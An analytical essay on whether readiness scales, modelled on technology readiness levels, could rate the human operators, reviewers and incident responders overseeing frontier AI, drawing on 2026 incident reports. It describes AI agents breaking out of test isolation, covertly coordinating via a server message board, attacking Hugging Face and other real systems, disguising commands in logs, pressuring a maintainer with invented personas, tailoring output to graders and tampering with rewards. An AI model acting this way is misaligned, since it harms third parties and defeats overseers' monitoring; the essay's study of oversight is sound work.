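# Readiness scales for the human overseers of frontier AI deployments

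## What do capability thresholds decide, and which people do they depend on?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and the companies that build them decide how to test, guard and release each one partly by capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which its developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. Although the threshold is defined by what the model can do, many of the safeguards that follow need people to run them. People set up the environment where the model works, read the activity that a monitor flags, and stop the run if the flagged problem is real. They are the model's human overseers, a term that covers anyone whose job is to keep an AI system within its limits.

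An overseer readiness scale would rate how well prepared the people overseeing a frontier AI deployment are, roughly as defense and space agencies use technology readiness levels to rate a new technology's maturity. No established scale of this kind seems to exist for frontier AI. Whether one would be worthwhile depends first on what capability thresholds already decide and how much they leave to people.

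### How a threshold works

Developers publish their thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in force since July 8. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated April 15, 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that it is still the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels".

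Companies set and use capability thresholds in much the same way. A developer picks a kind of catastrophe and writes down the ability that would make it more likely. For example, Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons describes a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Staff then test the model. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organization that evaluates AI models, the tests should draw out everything the model can do, and developers typically plan to run them during training, before deployment and after deployment. Someone compares the results with the threshold. If the model has reached it, the developer adds safeguards, restricts access or stops work.

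Frameworks differ in how binding that last step is. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group sets out the options and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

Anthropic began with a stricter policy and has since loosened it. Its first policy, in 2023, matched each capability level to a set of required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the history.) In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."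 It also stopped listing the exact controls that future capability levels would need because it found such lists too rigid. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research.

At Anthropic, a capability threshold now mostly triggers an argument about risk. Every three to six months, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on whether the company thinks its models have crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. Because there are fewer fixed rules, decisions depend more on the judgment of these people.

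A company can also pause releases when no threshold requires it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### A worked example: Astra

The clearest case of a threshold at work in 2026 is OpenAI's model Astra. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

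- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI had not yet established that Astra met either condition. But because the company could not rule it out, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

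In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws may have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI's staff built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well on that test too, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer once someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

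OpenAI then trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. It refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to talk it into disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task, and at first it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Some training had already stopped for two weeks after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and the largest run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the model went on general release two days after the September announcement.

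So the designation changed the timetable and terms of the release but did not prevent it. The framework allows a Critical model to be released if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the safety of the release depends heavily on whether the safeguards do what OpenAI believes they do.

### Operators, reviewers and incident responders

Most of the Astra safeguards have a person in them somewhere, and the people fall into three roles.

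An operator sets up and runs a model or agent, including its permissions, network access and test environment. An ordinary task is checking, before a cyber evaluation starts, that the agent can reach its practice targets and nothing on the open internet. Software can enforce that boundary, but somebody has to decide where it goes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the Hugging Face incident, the company cut off research runs that could execute code or use internet tools, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also reports that, before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal deployments and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored some other runs that had tools.

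A reviewer judges flagged outputs, actions, transcripts or training environments and decides whether each flag is real. For example, if a log shows that an agent retried a blocked command, the reviewer might have to work out whether it was correcting a typing error or trying to get round the block. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's April assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives an example of such work. Before training, the company scored its training environments for features that might reward a model for seeking power. None scored high, and people then read through the highest-scoring ones and found nothing concerning.

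That is mildly reassuring, but how much so depends on how often those readers would have spotted a bad environment if there had been one, and the passage doesn't include that rate. Anthropic's main check on training environments looks for loopholes that let a model earn reward without doing the task. Anthropic says, "We have not quantified the effectiveness of this evaluation pipeline." Staff fixed the many problems the check found, but it missed others, and the model trained on them.

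Sometimes the reviewer is the user rather than an employee of the developer. If OpenAI's monitor pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. Reviewing isn't the user's job, and the user presumably wants the task finished. In software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops instead.

An incident responder investigates an alert, decides whether to stop a system, and escalates and notifies others. Ordinarily, this means answering a page at an inconvenient hour and deciding whether a training run continues. OpenAI's August rules are unusually concrete. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text a model produces at each step) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning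 activity surfacing. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

This is a good default because a responder who cannot decide ends up stopping the run. It does not protect against a responder who is confidently wrong or who never sees the page.

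The automated part of a stop is much quicker than the human part. By November OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But a person has to give that order, and if both of August's half-hour windows ran to their full length, it would come about an hour after the trouble first surfaced. The same report describes an automatic halt, which needs no order, when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Even then, a person has to find out what happened and decide whether the run may restart.

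### What the frameworks require of these people

Anthropic's 21-page policy does not require training for operators, reviewers or incident responders, set a minimum number of them, give them authority to stop a run, or provide for any test of how well they do the job. The nearest provision is a general requirement that the Responsible Scaling Officer make sure the policy gets sufficient resources.

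The policy sets qualifications for one group, the external reviewers of Risk Reports. Anthropic commits to choosing reviewers who have significant expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, incentives to be candid, and no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there. Anthropic could write similar requirements for the people who operate the safeguards, but the policy has none.

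A public policy need not describe staff training, so Anthropic may well train and test its overseers without publishing the fact. An unpublished program could be a good one, but outsiders have no way to include it in an assessment.

The company does publish measured goals for machinery. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model past its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well against the company's chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties run against the biological filters between April and September. Nothing obvious prevents the company from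 setting a similar goal, with a stated bar, a comparison and a deadline, for the people who read flagged transcripts.

OpenAI has published more about the human side, mostly about what people are supposed to do. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit California and European law, covers incident detection, triage, response and reporting, and who is responsible for what. Blockport's summary, *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, describes a standard plan in which monitors, employees or users can raise an incident, and response teams then work out its cause and scope and contain it. A description of these duties doesn't show how quickly people carry them out.

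OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, came closer to testing people. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed its "safety drills," meant to test how well the company's culture would hold up in an emergency. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that works by trial and reward. The proposed guidelines cover operational practices and incident investigations as well as technical safeguards. Evidence about overseers could fit naturally in this documentation.

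Staffing can change while a framework stays the same. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is the same whichever account is correct.

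### Readiness gates

A readiness gate is a decision point that a project may pass only after someone has shown specified evidence of readiness. OpenAI used something very similar in August, though not under that name, when it kept Astra workloads paused until each met the new security requirements. The evidence concerned isolation and network controls. A similar gate for overseers might delay a training run until the responders on shift had shown that they could tell a real alert from a false one and halt a run in time.

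An example with invented numbers shows why this could matter. If a monitor flags 95 of every 100 dangerous actions, reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those flags, and responders act in time on nine tenths of the rest, the whole chain stops about 68 actions in 100. A company that had tested only the monitor would believe the figure was 95. It could reach that figure without misreporting anything, simply by assuming that the reviewers and responders made no mistakes.

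It seems too strong to say that a safeguard is absent because nobody has shown that its human part works. Untested reviewers will catch some problems, and a safeguard with a weak human part is usually better than none. But a threshold decision depends on the safeguards being good enough, which is hard to judge for a model at the Critical level when nobody knows how much the reviewers will catch.

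A more serious objection is that automation is replacing the human role. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, and automated monitors already make some of the stops. If that continues, a readiness scale for people could be obsolete before anyone agrees on it. I doubt it will be, or at least the trend is not entirely in that direction.

People still make the difficult decisions, such as whether a monitor has misfired and whether a halted run may restart. OpenAI hopes to align future models so well that its safeguards never trigger. If it succeeds, its responders will hardly ever handle a real case, and drills will be the only evidence that they can handle one.

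In its April assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the errors tolerable for a model of that ability, but said the same level of care would not be good enough for stronger future models.

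## How did the people overseeing frontier models perform in the incidents of 2026?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute broke into other organizations' systems or tried to deceive strangers online, though none of the tests called for this. All three organizations later published accounts of what the models did and how the people involved responded, including who noticed something odd, what they decided, and when they told those affected. These accounts are probably the closest available substitute for a performance record for overseers.

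Overseers mostly investigated quickly once an alert reached them. Much of the trouble came from runs that nobody was watching and from things that one group of staff knew and another didn't.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best documented case involves ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI says it ran the test with some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on isolation instead. It intended the agents to have no contact with the internet or one another, but they had access to Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other on that server, and by May 26 some had reached the internet.

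OpenAI staff saw this almost at once. Around May 26, an internal team observed an agent using the improvised message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not name the team in its report or say whom, if anyone, the team told.

The overseers had a second chance on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a machine tries many network connections in turn, often to look for a way in. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

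Of all the decisions in these accounts, this one looks most like a plain error of judgment, and the people who made it had most of the important facts. In their defense, a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a responder who sees an agent probing a network might reasonably think the test is going well. OpenAI also seems to have had no clear rules about which agent behaviors called for a stop, since it was still developing them two months later.

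But the responders also apparently missed that agents had held administrator access to Artifactory since the previous evening. OpenAI found out only after the agents had used the server so heavily that it crashed, late on July 4. While restoring it on July 5, responders discovered an unauthorized user account and other signs of a serious break-in. They opened a security incident and took the server offline the same day. By 01:16 UTC on July 6 they had a rebuilt server running. They reported the flaw to the software's developer, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

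This was a quick and competent response to a compromised server, but the server was only part of the problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board during the July incident, or see why it mattered that the agents were communicating. Yet their colleagues had seen message board activity in May, and the responders on June 27 had recognized what the board was. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

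OpenAI did not detect what happened next for eleven days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.)

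Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led responders to end the incident came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when accounts connected with Artifactory showed unusual activity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 secrets from the store where OpenAI keeps credentials for its cloud systems and created a new administrator account. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, and investigators at the two companies realized they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on July 21.

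OpenAI's staff took longer to shut down the whole family of models involved. They reported on July 23 that they had stopped all work with it, but on July 29 they found another version and shut that down too.

OpenAI was not running its monitors of model reasoning on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, although OpenAI's investigators tuned the monitoring for this kind of behavior with hindsight. The claim also doesn't cover how the team would have responded to the page. An alert did reach people on June 27, and they let the run continue.

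OpenAI seems to accept that its human oversight fell short. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) lists weaknesses in escalation and response among the causes, and promises clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. An outside account, IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), similarly describes gaps in monitoring and governance, and says staff missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behavior.

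### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on July 23 and found signs of trouble that day, so they stopped all cyber evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. On Monday, July 27, they tried to notify the three organizations whose systems Claude had entered but at first reached only two, neither of which had noticed anything.

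Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with its test partner, Irregular. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, but it attacked real companies instead. The earliest incidents date from April, so the connection went unnoticed for about three months.

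Someone could have found the fault with a simple check, by trying to load a web page from inside the environment before the test started. If the page loaded, the environment wasn't sealed. Anthropic says that carefully validating the internet connections would have helped, as would watching the logs live or reading more of the transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic was far from noticing one of the incidents by itself. Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic identified the incident only in the July review.

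In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He had asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unexpected network traffic before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. By his account, the company did not answer these questions. The answers would help to establish whether someone assigned to read the logs failed to do so, or whether the fault lies with whoever organized the work for not giving anyone that job.

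A much larger scan later brought the count to four. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases arose in evaluations built by the same partner. If the scan found most of the cases, the problem was probably specific to the working relationship with that partner.

### Flags that reviewers dismissed

The problem for Anthropic's reviewers of training environments was instead too many flags. Much of a model's training takes place in artificial environments that set it tasks and reward it for success. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged environments, but a person had to judge each one, and the faults accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. Staff also discovered that some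 runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which the company tries hard to avoid because it might teach a model to hide its thinking.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the environments' owners tested and repaired them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could win by cheating. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run.

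This was effectively a readiness gate, and a fairly demanding one, since it held up a month of changes, but it applied to the environments and not to the people judging them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long. The company says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It doesn't say how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed, so it isn't possible to work out their miss rate (the share of real failures that an overseer passes as harmless or never notices).

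One experiment gives some evidence of how much a wrongly dismissed flag could matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that it knew models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its test environment, attack simulated companies and tamper with its own reward. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. Ordinary training would dilute the flawed environments, so the experiment is better evidence of the kind of damage they do than of how much harm would come from missing a few.

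Overseers had at least one clear success in the same period, which depended on somebody finding an odd detail suspicious. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then still in training, had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that it was learning to tailor its output to its graders. They discarded three days of training, restarted from an earlier version of the model and changed the environments.

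### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

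The model's instructions were sensible but incomplete. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had presumably considered how a model might do damage on a website, but could easily have overlooked the risk of a polite message to the police.

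The immediate harm was small, because the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police were more bothered by the delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they called "unacceptable".

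Anthropic's large review of transcripts began only five days after the tip, but it covered cybersecurity evaluations, and this was an ordinary browsing task. In its October 9 report, the company said it had switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

### A faster stop in London

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident between July 25 and July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that the testers had not authorized. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

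On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network used to disguise the source of internet traffic. The team running the evaluation was reading the agent's activity within minutes. It soon found the malicious code, and the institute declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run, isolated the machines, and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

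At OpenAI, the equivalent interval on July 19 was more than five hours, and that covers only the time until responders started stopping runs. AISI was probably faster because its responders immediately brought in the people who ran the evaluation, who knew what the agent was supposed to be doing. It probably also helped that they stopped everything first and worked out the full extent over the following hours and days. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had instead formed a view about what the activity was and left the run going.

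Other advantages had little to do with the skill of AISI's staff. Tor traffic is harder to explain away than a port sweep in the middle of a hacking test. AISI had 122 runs to stop, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The alert also came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, when anyone working on cyber evaluations would have been watching for something similar. We don't know how the same team would have reacted in May, before the disclosure.

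AISI also responded quickly only once it was alerted. By then its agents had been misbehaving for up to three days, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. AISI had given the agents internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment soon enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge seem unsolvable within the rules. The project's maintainer, a volunteer outside the institute, prevented the worst outcome by reading the malicious code and refusing to approve it.

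### The Medicare portal

In a separate OpenAI incident on June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an internal agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by August 12, almost two months after it happened, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The team found it while searching billions of past runs after the Hugging Face incident.

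OpenAI then waited about another month to tell anyone in Australia. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time on September 10, using an address meant for security tips from the public. The email was five paragraphs long, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI has since said that it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but it concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

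The concession seems right, because an outside organization doesn't need a full account of an agent's behavior to fix a vulnerability in its website. This vulnerability was apparently still there in September, when the agency's staff finally tested the portal and confirmed it.

The Australian government then took more time to respond. Services Australia staff did not notice the email on the day it arrived. They found it at 2:12 p.m. on September 11, during a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking the claim after the weekend, on Monday, September 14, confirmed it on September 15 and notified the country's signals intelligence agency the same day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, twelve days after OpenAI had offered it a briefing.

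The government made the breach public on September 24. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious with OpenAI over the delay. They had good reason to be, although they caused some of the later delay themselves.

### How long each step took

The table lists the intervals, counting detection from when staff recognized that something had gone wrong. Where only a date is available, the interval is in whole days.

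| Incident | Start to detection | Detection to stop | Detection to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 days from the first intrusion (July 11 to 19) | 5 hours 34 minutes until the first runs stopped | 1 day (July 20) |
| Anthropic's partner-run tests | About 3 months (April to July 23) | Same day | 4 days (July 27) |
| Philadelphia tip | 81 days for detection and notification together (July 18 to October 7) | Live internet access off by October 9 | Included in the 81 days |
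| AISI | Up to 3 days (July 25 to 28) | Within 1 hour | Within 7 days for GitHub (by August 4) |
| Medicare portal, at OpenAI | Up to 55 days (June 18 to August 12) | Found in a review of past runs | At least 29 days (September 10) |
| Medicare portal, in Australia | About 36 hours from email to first reading | 5 days to confirm the flaw | 9 days to reach the prime minister's office |

The first row depends heavily on what counts as detection. If detection means the June 27 alert, when responders first understood that agents were communicating and moving through the network, OpenAI detected the problem two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and took 22 days to stop it. If detection means the sighting in late May, OpenAI took about eight weeks. A company could honestly publish any of these figures as its response time.

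Overseers generally stopped incidents quickly once they had decided that something was wrong. In three cases, this took an hour, an afternoon and a day. Detection was far slower, and notification took from one day to several weeks.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

Nearly everything known about what staff saw and decided comes from their employers. OpenAI's technical report focuses on technical lessons, and the company says it is separately reviewing its processes for responding to alignment incidents. OpenAI says in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it says they "should have".

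The investigation by METR and Redwood Research doesn't fill the gap, because it didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's plans for putting things right. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgment calls.

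The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and they published plenty that is unflattering to the company. One reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, therefore went too far in objecting that a report on these terms "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The dispute hardly matters for judging how the overseers performed, though, because the investigators did not set out to study those people or their decisions.

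The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to get through, and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors see. Even so, a reviewer who reads a transcript after the event can't assume that it is accurate.

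The Medicare timeline is the best supported, at least from September 10 onwards. A senator requested the documents and a minister released them, so OpenAI did not choose what to include.

Hindsight is harder to correct for. Readers now know what happened in July, but on June 27 the on-call staff knew only that a hacking test was producing suspicious traffic. Letting the run continue was careless if they had investigated only two similar false alarms that month, but it was an understandable mistake if they had investigated two hundred, since stopping the run every time might have made testing impossible. OpenAI has not published the number. The same problem applies to Anthropic's dismissed flags. Accounts of incidents leave out nearly all the times an overseer made the right call and nothing happened, so they can't show how good overseers are on average.

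### Failures of people, tools, staffing and organization

The advice on June 27 and the dismissed flags on Anthropic's training environments are the only two of these failures in which someone clearly looked at relevant evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. A readiness scale that tested individual judgment would have targeted those two and missed most of the rest.

Even those two are not purely personal. The on-call staff at OpenAI were making a decision that a written rule could have settled. Flags were reaching Anthropic's reviewers faster than people could deal with them, and someone with a long queue has an incentive to decide that a flag is false. Without workload figures, there is no way to tell a careless reviewer from an overloaded one. The backlog was certainly a staffing problem, or perhaps a problem of ambition, since Anthropic could also have built environments more slowly,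 as the freeze eventually made it do.

People often made mistakes in setup. Somebody at Anthropic or Irregular misunderstood the network arrangements, somebody at AISI got a prompt wrong, and somebody left forms off the list for Claude Haiku. Such mistakes are normal in any complicated job. These did damage because there was no check to catch them, and the lack of a check was the more serious failure. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation of every cyber evaluation before it begins. Routine checks like this would probably prevent more incidents than trying to recruit operators who don't make such mistakes.

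The missing monitoring was a failure of tools and of the managers who decided where to use them. Reviewers cannot fairly be blamed for missing what they were never shown. OpenAI had monitors that could have caught the ExploitGym agents but did not run them on those tests. Anthropic generally checked its evaluations only afterwards, using automated reviews of a sample of transcripts. AISI's monitoring was not designed to cover evaluations.

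There is little evidence about whether overseers had the authority to stop a run. None of the accounts describes anyone being refused when they wanted to halt one. Staff at AISI and Anthropic did stop everything, so they clearly could. It is less clear who could do so at OpenAI. The on-call staff in June "advised" on whether to stop, which may mean that someone else made the decision, and in August the company was still clarifying who had that authority. The five and a half hours on July 19 may reflect uncertainty about authority or the time it took to understand an ambiguous alert. Inadequate tools may also have contributed, since OpenAI is now developing a way for responders to find and halt all evaluations of a given type at once.

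OpenAI as a whole did worst at handover. By July 7, different people there had seen forbidden internet access, a message board, movement through the network and a server under hostile control. Together these would surely have been enough to delay the restart. Each group may have done its own job tolerably well, and even with individual training, the leaders in July would not have known what their colleagues had learned in May. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular was also a failed handover, between two companies.

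Late notification was mostly a choice. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its discovery within roughly a day, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Both incidents happened the same summer, and OpenAI evidently knew how to contact a victim quickly. It had an urgent reason to tell Hugging Face, because the stolen credentials might still have worked. It preferred to finish investigating before it told Services Australia, and no rule seems to have required faster notice. OpenAI then added to the delay by emailing an inbox that staff checked once a day, although Services Australia has a security operations center that works around the clock.

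## How does a technology readiness scale work, and does it predict results?

Defense and space agencies have been rating the readiness of new technology for about fifty years, so their records can be used to check whether projects with better ratings at the start turn out better. They mostly do, but the studies are small, and they give much weaker support to the claim that a project will do better if its managers wait for a higher rating.

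### The nine levels

A technology readiness level (TRL) rates how far engineers have proven a technology, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for successful use. Stan Sadin introduced the idea at NASA around 1974, as Metcalf, Schendt and Vera recount in *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (2022). The scale had seven levels until the 1990s, when it grew to nine.

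By the late 1990s, the Air Force Research Laboratory was using the levels to decide when a technology could move from research into a weapon program. In *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that the whole Department of Defense adopt TRLs or something similar. The department generally agreed and later required formal readiness assessments for its acquisition programs.

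The table shortens the definitions in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

| Level | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, for example in paper studies |
| 2 | A possible use, still speculative |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory work on separate parts |
| 4 | Basic parts working together in a laboratory |
| 5 | A more realistic assembly working in a simulated environment |
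| 6 | A representative prototype working in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A near-final prototype working in an operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system passing its tests under expected conditions |
| 9 | The finished system working on real missions |

### One component, from level 4 to level 7

Suppose a company is developing a sensor to warn helicopter pilots about overhead power lines. At level 4, engineers have wired a laser, a receiver and a processor together on a bench. The assembly looks nothing like a product, but it can detect a cable strung across the laboratory.

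For level 5, the engineers build a better version, connect it to the kind of power supply a helicopter has, and run it in a chamber that imitates fog and vibration. This is a "relevant environment", one that simulates the important stresses of real use. For level 6, they put a full prototype in a single box and test it in a more faithful simulation, perhaps on a shaking platform that overlooks a mock power line. For level 7, they test a near-final prototype in an operational environment by bolting it to a helicopter that a pilot flies toward real power lines.

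The hardware improves along the way, but the detector's job stays the same. The engineers mainly make the tests more realistic. Each new test removes something that made the previous one easier than the job, such as a steady bench, a clean lens or a cable whose position everybody already knew.

The definitions don't set a minimum score, so a detector that found 19 power lines in 20 and another that found 15 in 20 could both reach level 7 if someone judged that both worked. Programs have to set performance and cost targets separately. Ford did this with a night vision system for drivers. Its engineers had brought the system to level 8, but the vehicle team turned it down because it cost too much.

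### How the scale becomes a gate

A scale becomes a gate when someone has the authority to hold a project back until it reaches a stated level. In US defense programs, staff first identify the critical technologies. The Department of Defense counts a technology as critical if the system can't meet its requirements without it and if the technology, or the way the program uses it, is new or poses a major technological risk. The power line detector might well qualify, but its mounting bolts would not. Assessors then rate each critical technology using evidence such as test results, and compare the rating with the level the program needs at that point.

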